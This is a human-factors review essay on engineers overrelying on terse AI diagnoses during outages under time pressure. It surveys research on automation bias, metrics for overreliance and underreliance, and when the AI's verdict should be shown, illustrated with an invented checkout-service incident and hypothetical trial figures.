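# Terse AI Diagnoses and Overreliance Among Engineers Under Time Pressure

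## What a diagnostic aid tells an engineer, and how reliance on it goes wrong

A diagnostic aid is an AI or automated system that names the likely cause of a fault and may propose a remedy. Engineers consult such aids when an online service goes down or an alarm sounds in a plant, often with only minutes or seconds to act. The aid's conclusion about the cause, called its verdict, may arrive as terse output, which is a line or two of text with or without supporting evidence. Acting at once on a correct verdict shortens the outage, but a wrong verdict can send the engineer to repair something that works while the real fault continues to do damage. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since the 1990s why trained people follow wrong advice from automation. The arrival of language models that write fluent diagnoses has made the question pressing again.

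### An alarm at 02:40

Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another over a network, and the companies that run these services keep an engineer on call around the clock. When monitoring software detects trouble, the engineer has to work out what broke, whom it affects and how to restore it, while colleagues ask for updates, more alarms arrive and customers are unable to pay. A control-room operator in a power station has a similar job, responding to alarms while keeping the rest of the plant steady.

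Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes one such night for the team behind the coding tool Kiro. An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and an AI agent put its diagnosis on the ticket thirteen and a half minutes later. The on-call engineer had only to read the diagnosis and decide, and replied with a single sentence.

That decision is harder than it looks, because the symptom often appears far from the cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service whose new release stores data in a cache that never stops growing. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to reclaim it, payments slow down, the checkout service retries the slow calls, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. The alarm that fires is for delay, which is several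 steps removed from the faulty release. Restarting part of the service may reduce the delay for a while, but it doesn't remove the fault.

In an invented incident of the same kind, an online shop's checkout service begins to fail at 02:40. The aid posts this message: "The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool. Roll it back." A deployment is the release of a new version of the code, and rolling it back means returning to the old version. The connection pool is a fixed set of open database connections that all checkout requests share. When every connection is busy, new requests wait and then fail.

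The pool is indeed out of free connections, but the cause is a slow storage node (a machine that holds part of the database), not the deployment. Each query takes longer, so each request keeps its connection longer, until none are free. A rollback restarts the checkout service and releases the connections, so the verdict looks right for a few minutes. Then the errors return. The engineer has lost a quarter of an hour and now has reason to believe that the deployment has been ruled out and that this is a new problem.

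A current model could plausibly make this mistake. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causation from correlation. A deployment fifteen minutes before a failure is a strong correlation that a model could mistake for a cause. Beth Adele Long, an incident specialist quoted in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), also holds that bad AI predictions hurt responders' performance much more than good ones help it. This is her judgement as a practitioner, and she gives no figures.

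### Who uses such aids in 2026

In software operations, most diagnostic aids advise and a person acts. Zhao and colleagues at Zhejiang University audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen were copilots, which offer advice for a human to judge and carry out. Six could investigate on their own but only read data, and two could change the running service within narrow limits. Trials of such aids are typically small. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, evaluated an aid for incidents on Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run their services, with six engineers from one on-call team. Those engineers verify each command before they run it. They were also judging their own organisation's tool, which gave them some reason to judge it favourably.

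Nuclear plants have moved more slowly towards automated diagnosis. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (August 2026) describes NIVA, an assistant developed with help from industry bodies that answers questions using technical, regulatory and operational records. Constellation Energy, the owner of the largest US nuclear fleet, already uses it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). NIVA searches documents but does not diagnose alarms. A research system at the US Argonne National Laboratory comes closer. It combines a fault-diagnosis program with generative AI that puts the result into plain language for operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

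Diagnostic aids have quickly become far more accurate. The best predictor tested in *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which was built on GPT-4, named the right cause in 43.4% of cloud incidents. In October 2026, an agent from Cognition found and repaired every fault in the SREGym-Lite benchmark, according to *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An engineer using an aid that accurate will see few wrong diagnoses, and each will usually follow a long run of correct ones.

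### Four things that "terse" can mean

"Terse" can mean that a diagnosis has few words. It can also mean that the diagnosis omits the reasoning that leads to the verdict, evidence the engineer can inspect independently of the aid (such as a log line or a graph), or any indication of how likely the verdict is to be right. The 02:40 message is terse in all four ways. Each version below changes one of them and, as far as the wording allows, leaves the others alone.

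| What changes | The message |
|---|---|
| Length | The checkout service is currently experiencing a disruption that affects customers who wish to complete a purchase. The disruption is due to the 02:25 deployment, which has exhausted the pool of connections between the service and its database. The recommended course of action is to roll the deployment back to the previous version and then to confirm that the service has returned to normal. |
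| Reasoning | New code can fail to release connections, and that blocks checkout. The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool. Roll it back. |
| Evidence | The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool (100 of 100 connections in use since 02:38, see graph). Roll it back. |
| Confidence | The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool (60% confident). Roll it back. |

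The long version is the least useful because it takes several times as long to read and gives the engineer nothing further to check. The version with reasoning offers a sensible argument but no observation from that night. The version with evidence contains a true, checkable fact, but that fact fits the slow storage node just as well as the deployment. An engineer could open the graph, see the full pool and become more convinced of the wrong cause. A graph of storage response times would have pointed to the storage node instead.

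A one-line verdict and a full incident report differ in all of these properties at once. If engineers make fewer mistakes with the report, comparing the two can't show whether the improvement came from the evidence, the stated doubt, or the extra minute of reading.

### Following wrong verdicts and rejecting right ones

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The engineer who rolls back the deployment at 02:40 relies too much on the aid. If the deployment had been at fault, an engineer who ignored the message and spent twenty minutes in the logs would have relied on it too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls these errors misuse and disuse, and defines misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates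 disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Overreliance produces two types of error. A commission error is a wrong action that a person takes because the aid recommended it or gave a wrong diagnosis. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it. Lee and See recount an omission error on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. One message can cause both types of error. In the invented incident, the rollback is a commission error, and the engineer also makes an omission error if they never look at the storage node because the aid did not mention it.

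Two further terms describe the causes of the errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Complacency is monitoring or checking the automation too little. The term automation bias developed in research on decision aids, and complacency in research on autopilots and other systems that run by themselves. Researchers long studied the two separately.

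### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap because both involve attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and neglects the automated one because it seems to need less attention than the manual ones. Automation bias is partly a bias in decision-making, but they concluded that it depends on similar attentional processes. The person accepts the aid's verdict without attending to contrary information closely enough for it to change the decision. The strength of these effects depends on the combination of person, situation and aid. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training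 nor instructions prevented automation bias.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, a red light came on, a timer started, and an aid offered a diagnosis that the student could confirm or veto. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record carbon dioxide values every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. They had trained for about four hours, passed a test in diagnosing the faults by hand, and been explicitly warned to cross-check the aid every time.

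After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and eleven students followed it. Six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had looked at them all. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five could not report them correctly. Three, for example, remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Only one student recalled the contradictory readings and still followed the aid, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, just four had similar trouble remembering what they had checked.

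Students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Half had seen it fail once at the start of the session, and two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, against nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. This is in slight tension with the finding that training does not prevent automation bias, though a sharp reduction is not prevention, and seeing an aid fail is different from hearing that it might. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless, at least over the range tested, although Reichenbach and colleagues had expected it to. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty.

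Eleven errors are too few to estimate the proportions reliably, and the overall rate of one in eight is specific to this simulator. The students chose among seven known faults and knew which readings would identify the right one. An engineer in an outage has no fixed list of causes and must first think of looking at storage. That makes a proper check harder than it was in the laboratory, although working engineers have knowledge of their own systems that the students lacked. Engineers, like the students, can probably open the right graph without taking in what it shows.

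### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Engineers' answers about whether they trust an aid are not enough to infer how they will use it. Lee and See explain that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but workload, self-confidence and shortage of time affect whether people act on that intention. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. With a diagnostic aid, time pressure can also increase reliance. An engineer with real doubts about the diagnosis may roll back because a proper check would take ten minutes and the shop is losing orders.

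In the spacecraft experiment, students who saw the aid fail early lost trust in it. Their trust recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses, but they still inspected 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found the opposite mismatch between trust and behavior. Most respondents reported caution about using a language model's output without review, yet many described routinely turning to the model as their main source of help. The survey covers everyday development work, not outages, but it gives a reason to distrust any evaluation of an aid that relies on a questionnaire about trust.

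### Two opposed expectations

Many designers expect engineers to accept a bare diagnosis blindly, because it gives them nothing to test it against, an independent search takes minutes, and under load it is easiest to do what the message recommends. The remedy on this view is to show more. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers need the evidence, the rejected alternatives and the remaining doubts as well as a fluent answer. *Log-Insight* (2026) offers some support from a deployed tool. It reports that engineers at first hesitated to act on generated summaries during serious outages, and that the operations team later named the ability to verify individual hints as the main reason for adopting the tool. The early hesitation suggests that a diagnosis without support can also lead to underreliance. The tool's adoption does not show whether engineers got better at catching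 wrong diagnoses.

The opposing view is that an explanation persuades whether or not the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues observe that wrong root causes from language models usually look correct and that fluent writing hides the errors, so they want each verdict to carry a calibrated confidence estimate. The 02:40 incident would produce a convincing false explanation: new code went out at 02:25, the pool was full by 02:38, and checkout failed at 02:40. Each statement is true, and a tired engineer may take the orderly story as proof. The example of the students who looked without seeing suggests that showing more on the screen does not necessarily lead to more checking. Still, an explanation can also expose a wrong verdict. If the message blames code that fails to release connections, and the engineer knows that the deployment only changed the wording on a button, they can reject the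 explanation in seconds.

The two expectations lead to different predictions when engineers receive a mix of right and wrong verdicts, some bare and some with support. If bare verdicts are the danger, support should lead engineers to follow fewer of the wrong verdicts while still following the right ones. If explanations merely persuade, support should make engineers accept more of both. Either prediction could hold for one type of support and fail for another, because an engineer given a paragraph of reasoning has to judge an argument, while one given a storage graph can look at data that did not come from the aid.

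## How to measure whether engineers rely too much or too little

To find out whether an explanation helps engineers or merely persuades them, an evaluator has to count the incidents in which the aid was right separately from those in which it was wrong:

*Overreliance rate = wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts*

*Underreliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts*

The choice of denominator matters most when the aid is very accurate. If an aid is right in 98 of 100 incidents, engineers have only two chances to overrely on it. If they follow it both times, overreliance causes only two errors per hundred incidents, but the overreliance rate is 100%.

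The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis and what counts as following it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output is often partly correct and that people may accept one part while doubting another, so a simple record of acceptance or rejection doesn't capture their response well. The 02:40 message is partly correct, since the connection pool was full, but it counts as wrong because it names the wrong cause. An engineer follows it by treating the deployment as the cause.

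### One hundred incidents and three formats

In a hypothetical trial, a company replays 100 past incidents to its engineers and shows them an AI aid's diagnoses in three formats. The aid is right in 80 incidents and wrong in 20.

| | Format A | Format B | Format C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed (of 80) | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts followed (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
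| Overreliance rate | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Appropriate decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 | 87 |

A decision is appropriate if the engineer follows a right verdict or rejects a wrong one. Engineers make 82 appropriate decisions out of 100 with either format A or format B, but with B they reject five fewer right verdicts and accept five more wrong ones. An engineer who followed all 100 verdicts without reading them would make 80 appropriate decisions, because 80 of the verdicts are right.

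The tie also obscures a difference in lost time. Suppose rejecting a right verdict leads to 20 minutes of needless searching and following a wrong one wastes an hour. Over the hundred incidents, the engineers would lose 760 minutes with A, 960 with B and 460 with C.

Experimenters do not always report enough to reveal such a trade-off. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. In the invented trial, that measure would rank B first (92 verdicts followed) and C last (77). Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so researchers have tested these measures mostly on people who know little about the task.

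### What a first diagnosis adds

These two rates cannot show whether the aid changed anyone's mind. An engineer who already suspected the deployment would have rolled it back without the message. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then look only at cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right:

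*Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right*

*Relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong*

Suppose the engineers using Format A had written down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's verdict each time. In the 80 incidents where the AI was right, they already had the right cause in 50 and switched to it in 22 of the other 30. Relative AI reliance is 22/30, or 73%. In the 20 incidents where the AI was wrong, they first had the right cause in eight and kept it in six of those, so relative self-reliance is 6/8, or 75%.

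That looks good for a format with an overreliance rate of 50%. The difference comes from the other 12 incidents, in which the engineer's first guess was also wrong. Engineers followed the aid in eight of these, and the formula excludes all 12. This omission is harmless when a task has only two possible answers, because a person whose first guess is wrong already agrees with the aid's wrong answer. But an outage has many possible causes. An engineer might first suspect a surge in traffic, then blame the deployment because the aid names it, and never check the storage node. Most people would call that overreliance, but relative self-reliance doesn't count it.

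High relative self-reliance can also mean that people rarely change their answers, whether the advice is right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, meaning that participants switched in 30% of the cases where switching would have corrected them. They also switched in 28% of the cases where switching misled them, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. When the program highlighted the words that had influenced it, these switching rates rose to 39% and 31%. The first increase was borderline significant and the second was well short of significance. Participants' own judgements were right only about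 55% of the time, so they had little knowledge to test the advice against. Engineers should have more knowledge of their own systems.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well engineers tell right verdicts from wrong ones and how readily they accept verdicts in general. Researchers developed the theory to study how people detect faint signals in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's errors.

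In this account, each verdict strikes the engineer as more or less plausible. Right verdicts seem more plausible on average, but some wrong verdicts seem more plausible than some right ones. The engineer follows every verdict whose plausibility exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average plausibility of right verdicts and that of wrong ones. The threshold can move without changing that distance.

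Let H be the share of right verdicts followed and F the share of wrong verdicts followed, which is the overreliance rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and zero means none. The criterion c gives the position of the threshold. It is negative when a person accepts verdicts readily and positive when they tend to reject them.

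| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Format B | 0.9625 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1.11 | −1.23 |
| Format C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 1.96 | −0.30 |

With format B, engineers accept 77 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. If they kept the discrimination they have with A and lowered their threshold enough to accept 77 right verdicts, they would accept about 14 wrong ones. B's results are therefore close to what a lower threshold alone would produce, and only C improves discrimination.

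The formulas assume that plausibility varies equally in both groups, and they need a reasonable number of wrong verdicts. If engineers using Format C had followed one more wrong verdict, d′ would fall from 1.96 to 1.81. If they had followed none, z(F) would be undefined. Analysts usually handle this by counting half a verdict as followed instead of zero.

A simpler ratio mixes discrimination with caution. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the before-and-after method to advice from language models, divides the rate of reliance on right advice by the rate of reliance on wrong advice. The same division, H/F, gives 1.8 for Format A and 3.6 for Format C. A very sceptical engineer who follows only 40 of the 80 right verdicts and two of the 20 wrong ones has a ratio of 5, the highest of all, but a d′ of 1.28, the same as with Format A. The ratio is high because this engineer refuses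 a great deal of advice, most of it good.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. If a wrong rollback wastes 60 minutes and a needless search wastes 20, following a verdict saves time on average when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. In a plant where the wrong action could damage a turbine, the threshold should be far higher.

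### Persuasive and informative formats

A persuasive format makes people more likely to accept verdicts without making them better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. An informative format improves that ability, called discrimination. A single format can have both effects. Compared with Format A, Format B is persuasive and Format C is informative.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a persuasive effect can be mistaken for an improvement. Adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Explanations made people follow advice more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an aid is right more than half the time, making people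 equally more likely to accept right and wrong advice will raise the overall share of appropriate decisions.

The opposite can also happen, where people's scores stay the same but the way they decide changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 online participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some received only evidence. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But recommendations lowered the threshold c by 0.19 compared with working alone, and recommendations with explanations and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone had no significant effect on c, though people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher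 d′ but the same shift in threshold. Because c was measured on whether a theme was present, not on whether the advice was right, a lower c means that people said "yes" on less evidence, which is close to but not the same as being readier to believe the aid.

A larger body of data gives little reason to expect explanations to be informative by default. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses by dermatologists and endoscopists. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4, although this can't be compared directly with the values for Formats A to C, which include cases where the engineer agreed from the start. A further 16 conditions with explanations showed no clear overall pattern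 in either d′ or c.

People in these datasets tended to reject advice, and some would have done better if persuaded to accept it. In one dataset, the AI judged 87% of hotel reviews correctly and people working alone judged 51% correctly, so accepting more advice would have helped. Many engineers asked at 02:40 would have no diagnosis of their own to defend, and may tend to accept advice instead. Persuasion improves results only while the AI is mostly right, because a format that helps an engineer accept a correct rollback will make a mistaken one look just as good.

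### Why a trust questionnaire can't replace the counts

A trust score is one number for the whole aid, so it cannot measure discrimination, which is the difference between what engineers do when the aid is right and what they do when it is wrong. Even if trust predicted acceptance perfectly, the score would show only how many verdicts engineers follow. In the invented trial, Format B would get the higher score.

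Self-reported reliance does not predict even acceptance of an AI's recommendations very well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with what they did. Their answers had a correlation of 0.425 with following its recommendations, so they accounted for 18% of the variation in that behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system. A format that gets engineers to look at the evidence might therefore lower the reliance they report.

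Questionnaires can also miss changes in reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, while relative AI reliance rose by nine points. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) likewise found more overreliance when participants had more to lose, although median trust was 3.38 in both groups. A questionnaire can still help explain why engineers avoid a tool.

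### When a check is worth the time it takes

Lowering the overreliance rate can take more time than it is worth, because each check delays the repair and most checks of an accurate aid only confirm that it was right.

Let p be the chance that the verdict is right, L the time lost by acting on a wrong one, and t the time a check takes. Let d be the chance that the check exposes a wrong verdict (it has nothing to do with d′). An engineer who acts at once loses (1 − p) × L on average. An engineer who checks first loses t every time, plus L on the occasions when the verdict is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to t + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is better when:

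*(1 − p) × d × L > t*

With p = 0.9, d = 0.8 and L = 60 minutes, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes, so a three-minute check saves time on average but a six-minute check does not. Over 100 incidents, engineers who never check lose 600 minutes to the ten wrong verdicts. If they always check, they follow only two wrong verdicts, and their total loss, including the time spent checking, is 420 minutes with the three-minute check and 720 with the six-minute check.

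Under this rule, a check's quality matters as much as its speed. In the 02:40 incident, the connection pool graph opens in seconds but fits either cause, so its d is close to zero and it isn't worth opening. The storage graph might be worth checking even if it takes longer to find. A check can also raise a false alarm about a correct verdict. If that happens 5% of the time and wastes 20 minutes, the benefit falls by 0.9 minutes to 3.9, so the three-minute check is still worth doing.

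An engineer can therefore act on an unchecked wrong verdict and still have used good judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. An engineer who skips a six-minute check and acts on a wrong verdict has overrelied if judged by the outcome, even though their strategy was the better bet. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when nobody can detect an error, people should follow whichever performs better on average, the person or the AI.

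Counts of right and wrong decisions can't distinguish a reasonable risk from carelessness. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supplemented such counts with mouse and keyboard records from 77 people using a language model that gave them planted errors. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions at the start and paste in whole passages, while those who caught more read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. A similar record could show which graphs an engineer opened before the rollback, but not whether the engineer took in what the graphs displayed, which is where several students in the spacecraft experiment failed.

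Nobody knows p for the incident at hand. The 90% is an average over past incidents, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose five incidents in six are routine and the aid is right in 98% of them, while the sixth is unfamiliar and the aid is right only half the time. The average is still 90%, but checking the aid's verdict is worth just under one minute in a routine incident and 24 minutes in an unfamiliar one. An engineer who applied the average would check too much in routine incidents and far too little in unfamiliar ones.

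This objection limits the rule, but the rule is still usable because the engineer needs only a rough estimate of p. With the same d and L, the six-minute check is worth doing whenever the verdict's chance of being right is below 87.5%. If nobody on the team has seen the alarm before, that may be reason enough to think the chance is below that threshold.

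## What time pressure does, and whether the verdict should come first

During an outage at 02:40, it is hard to think clearly enough to weigh a six-minute check against an hour of lost work. Customers can't pay, messages keep arriving, a wrong step could make things worse, and the engineer was asleep a few minutes ago. Researchers often use "pressure" to cover four things that may affect people differently. A deadline limits the time for a decision, competing tasks take attention away from it, high stakes make a mistake more harmful, and fatigue leaves the engineer with less energy to avoid one. Most experiments vary one of these at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret but less representative of a real night on call.

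### Less time to decide

People use an aid less accurately when they have less time, even if the aid explains its recommendations. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants assign uninhabited vehicles to missions. An automated aid recommended a vehicle for each mission, and participants accepted or rejected the recommendation after either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they made more mistakes and reported a higher workload. A transparency display, which shows the factors, data or projected outcomes behind a recommendation, improved their accuracy but did not reduce the effects of time pressure, so designers can't rely on it to offset them.

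Experienced professionals also rely more on an aid when they have to hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers calculated the AI's weight in each final estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting its figure. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

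The AI's estimates were helpful on average, so giving them more weight is not necessarily overreliance. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 percentage points alone and 12.2 with the AI. Without the countdown, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as clear harm if an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a threshold and the expert then moved to the wrong side along with a wrong AI estimate. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per group are too few to be confident about that difference. Some of the experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even if they had seen no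 AI estimate.

For an engineer, the number of reversals matters more than the average weight given to the AI's advice. A pathologist can move an estimate halfway towards the AI's figure, but an engineer has to either roll back the deployment or leave it. Relying slightly more on the verdict matters only when it changes that decision, and in this small experiment the countdown did not make such changes more common.

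People may also hurry more than a deadline requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) gave 302 online participants the hotel-review task that Schemmer and colleagues had used. The advice was again wrong half the time, and participants again decided both before and after seeing it. For eight of the 24 reviews, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average on these, compared with 30 without a limit, so most of them left time unused.

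Participants' accuracy fell under the time limit. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". Participants who received explanations also switched to right advice less often and rejected wrong advice less often under the time limit, although time pressure was not a statistically significant predictor of either. A running clock on an incident page might similarly lead engineers to skip a check they had time for.

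### More to lose

Higher stakes make people take longer, but the extra time does not reliably help them catch the AI's errors. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from images of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy was too low. The other read that it was mild and stood to lose £1.50. The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI but followed more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

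In the low-stakes group, when a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong, an extra standard deviation of decision time went with roughly triple the odds of keeping the right answer. Johnson concludes that participants in the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The published estimates support a weaker claim, that extra time made almost no difference in that group, because multiplying the odds ratio for time (3.09) by the adjustment for high stakes (0.32) gives 0.99.

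Haduong and Smith got less clear results when they raised the stakes. For another eight reviews, participants gained 50 cents for each right answer and also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. They took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They kept their correct judgements slightly less often than before when the advice came with no explanation or with one written by ChatGPT. When the program instead highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, they kept their correct judgements as often as before and accepted more right advice.

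The two experiments therefore conflict on whether higher stakes increase overreliance. One possible reason is that people can barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, so thinking harder doesn't help them much. The stakes were also only a few pounds or dollars, far less than in an outage. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that people will catch an aid's mistakes if they know the decision is important. Adding a warning such as "critical incident, review carefully" to a verdict may slow engineers down without helping them decide what to review.

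### Competing tasks and lost sleep

In practice, time pressure usually comes from a backlog of work rather than a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, and an on-call engineer with several alarms is in a similar position. Competing tasks therefore often both cause the shortage of time and divide attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review linked complacency to this kind of workload, but people also follow wrong advice when they have only one task, especially if the advice is hard to check.

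Surprisingly, students in one experiment were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when they were short of sleep. The experiment used the same simulated spacecraft life-support system in which students had looked at readings without taking them in. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the last one it handled in the second session, which it got wrong. Seven of the 16 students who received this wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

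The students checked the aid more thoroughly when they were tired. At night, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds during the day. They were also slower at night at a side task, clicking on an icon, which suggests that they put the diagnosis first. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had looked at 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, on average, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them.

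The students probably knew that they were impaired and tried to make up for it. That is a reason for designers not to assume that night-shift engineers will accept every diagnosis the aid gives. But only eight students made the error, and their workload was light enough that they could take extra care. An engineer who has just woken up to three alarms may not be able to do that, whereas the students had been working in the simulator for hours when the wrong diagnosis came.

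Half of the students in the experiment had a version of the aid that carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. With this version, they found faults as quickly at night as during the day. When they then had to diagnose faults without the aid, they were much slower at night than during the day. An on-call team that loses its aid at night might slow down in the same way.

### Three ways to time the verdict

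Designers can't remove the pressure of an outage, but they can choose when the engineer sees the verdict. A verdict-first aid shows it as soon as it is ready. An aid can also ask the engineer to record a suspected cause first, or it can present the verdict on request, keeping it hidden until the engineer clicks to see it.

The last two are examples of cognitive forcing, or interrupting people so that they think before they accept an answer. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the practice comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021 and found that people overrelied less when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited the most. A drawback of that early work, Ghosh and colleagues note, is that people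 often disliked the methods that reduced overreliance the most. The participants also had no deadline.

The order might matter even more when time is short. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) bases this expectation on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Adjusting away from that information takes effort, and people stop adjusting sooner under a deadline. An engineer who is short of time would likely stay closer to whichever came first, the AI's verdict or their own guess.

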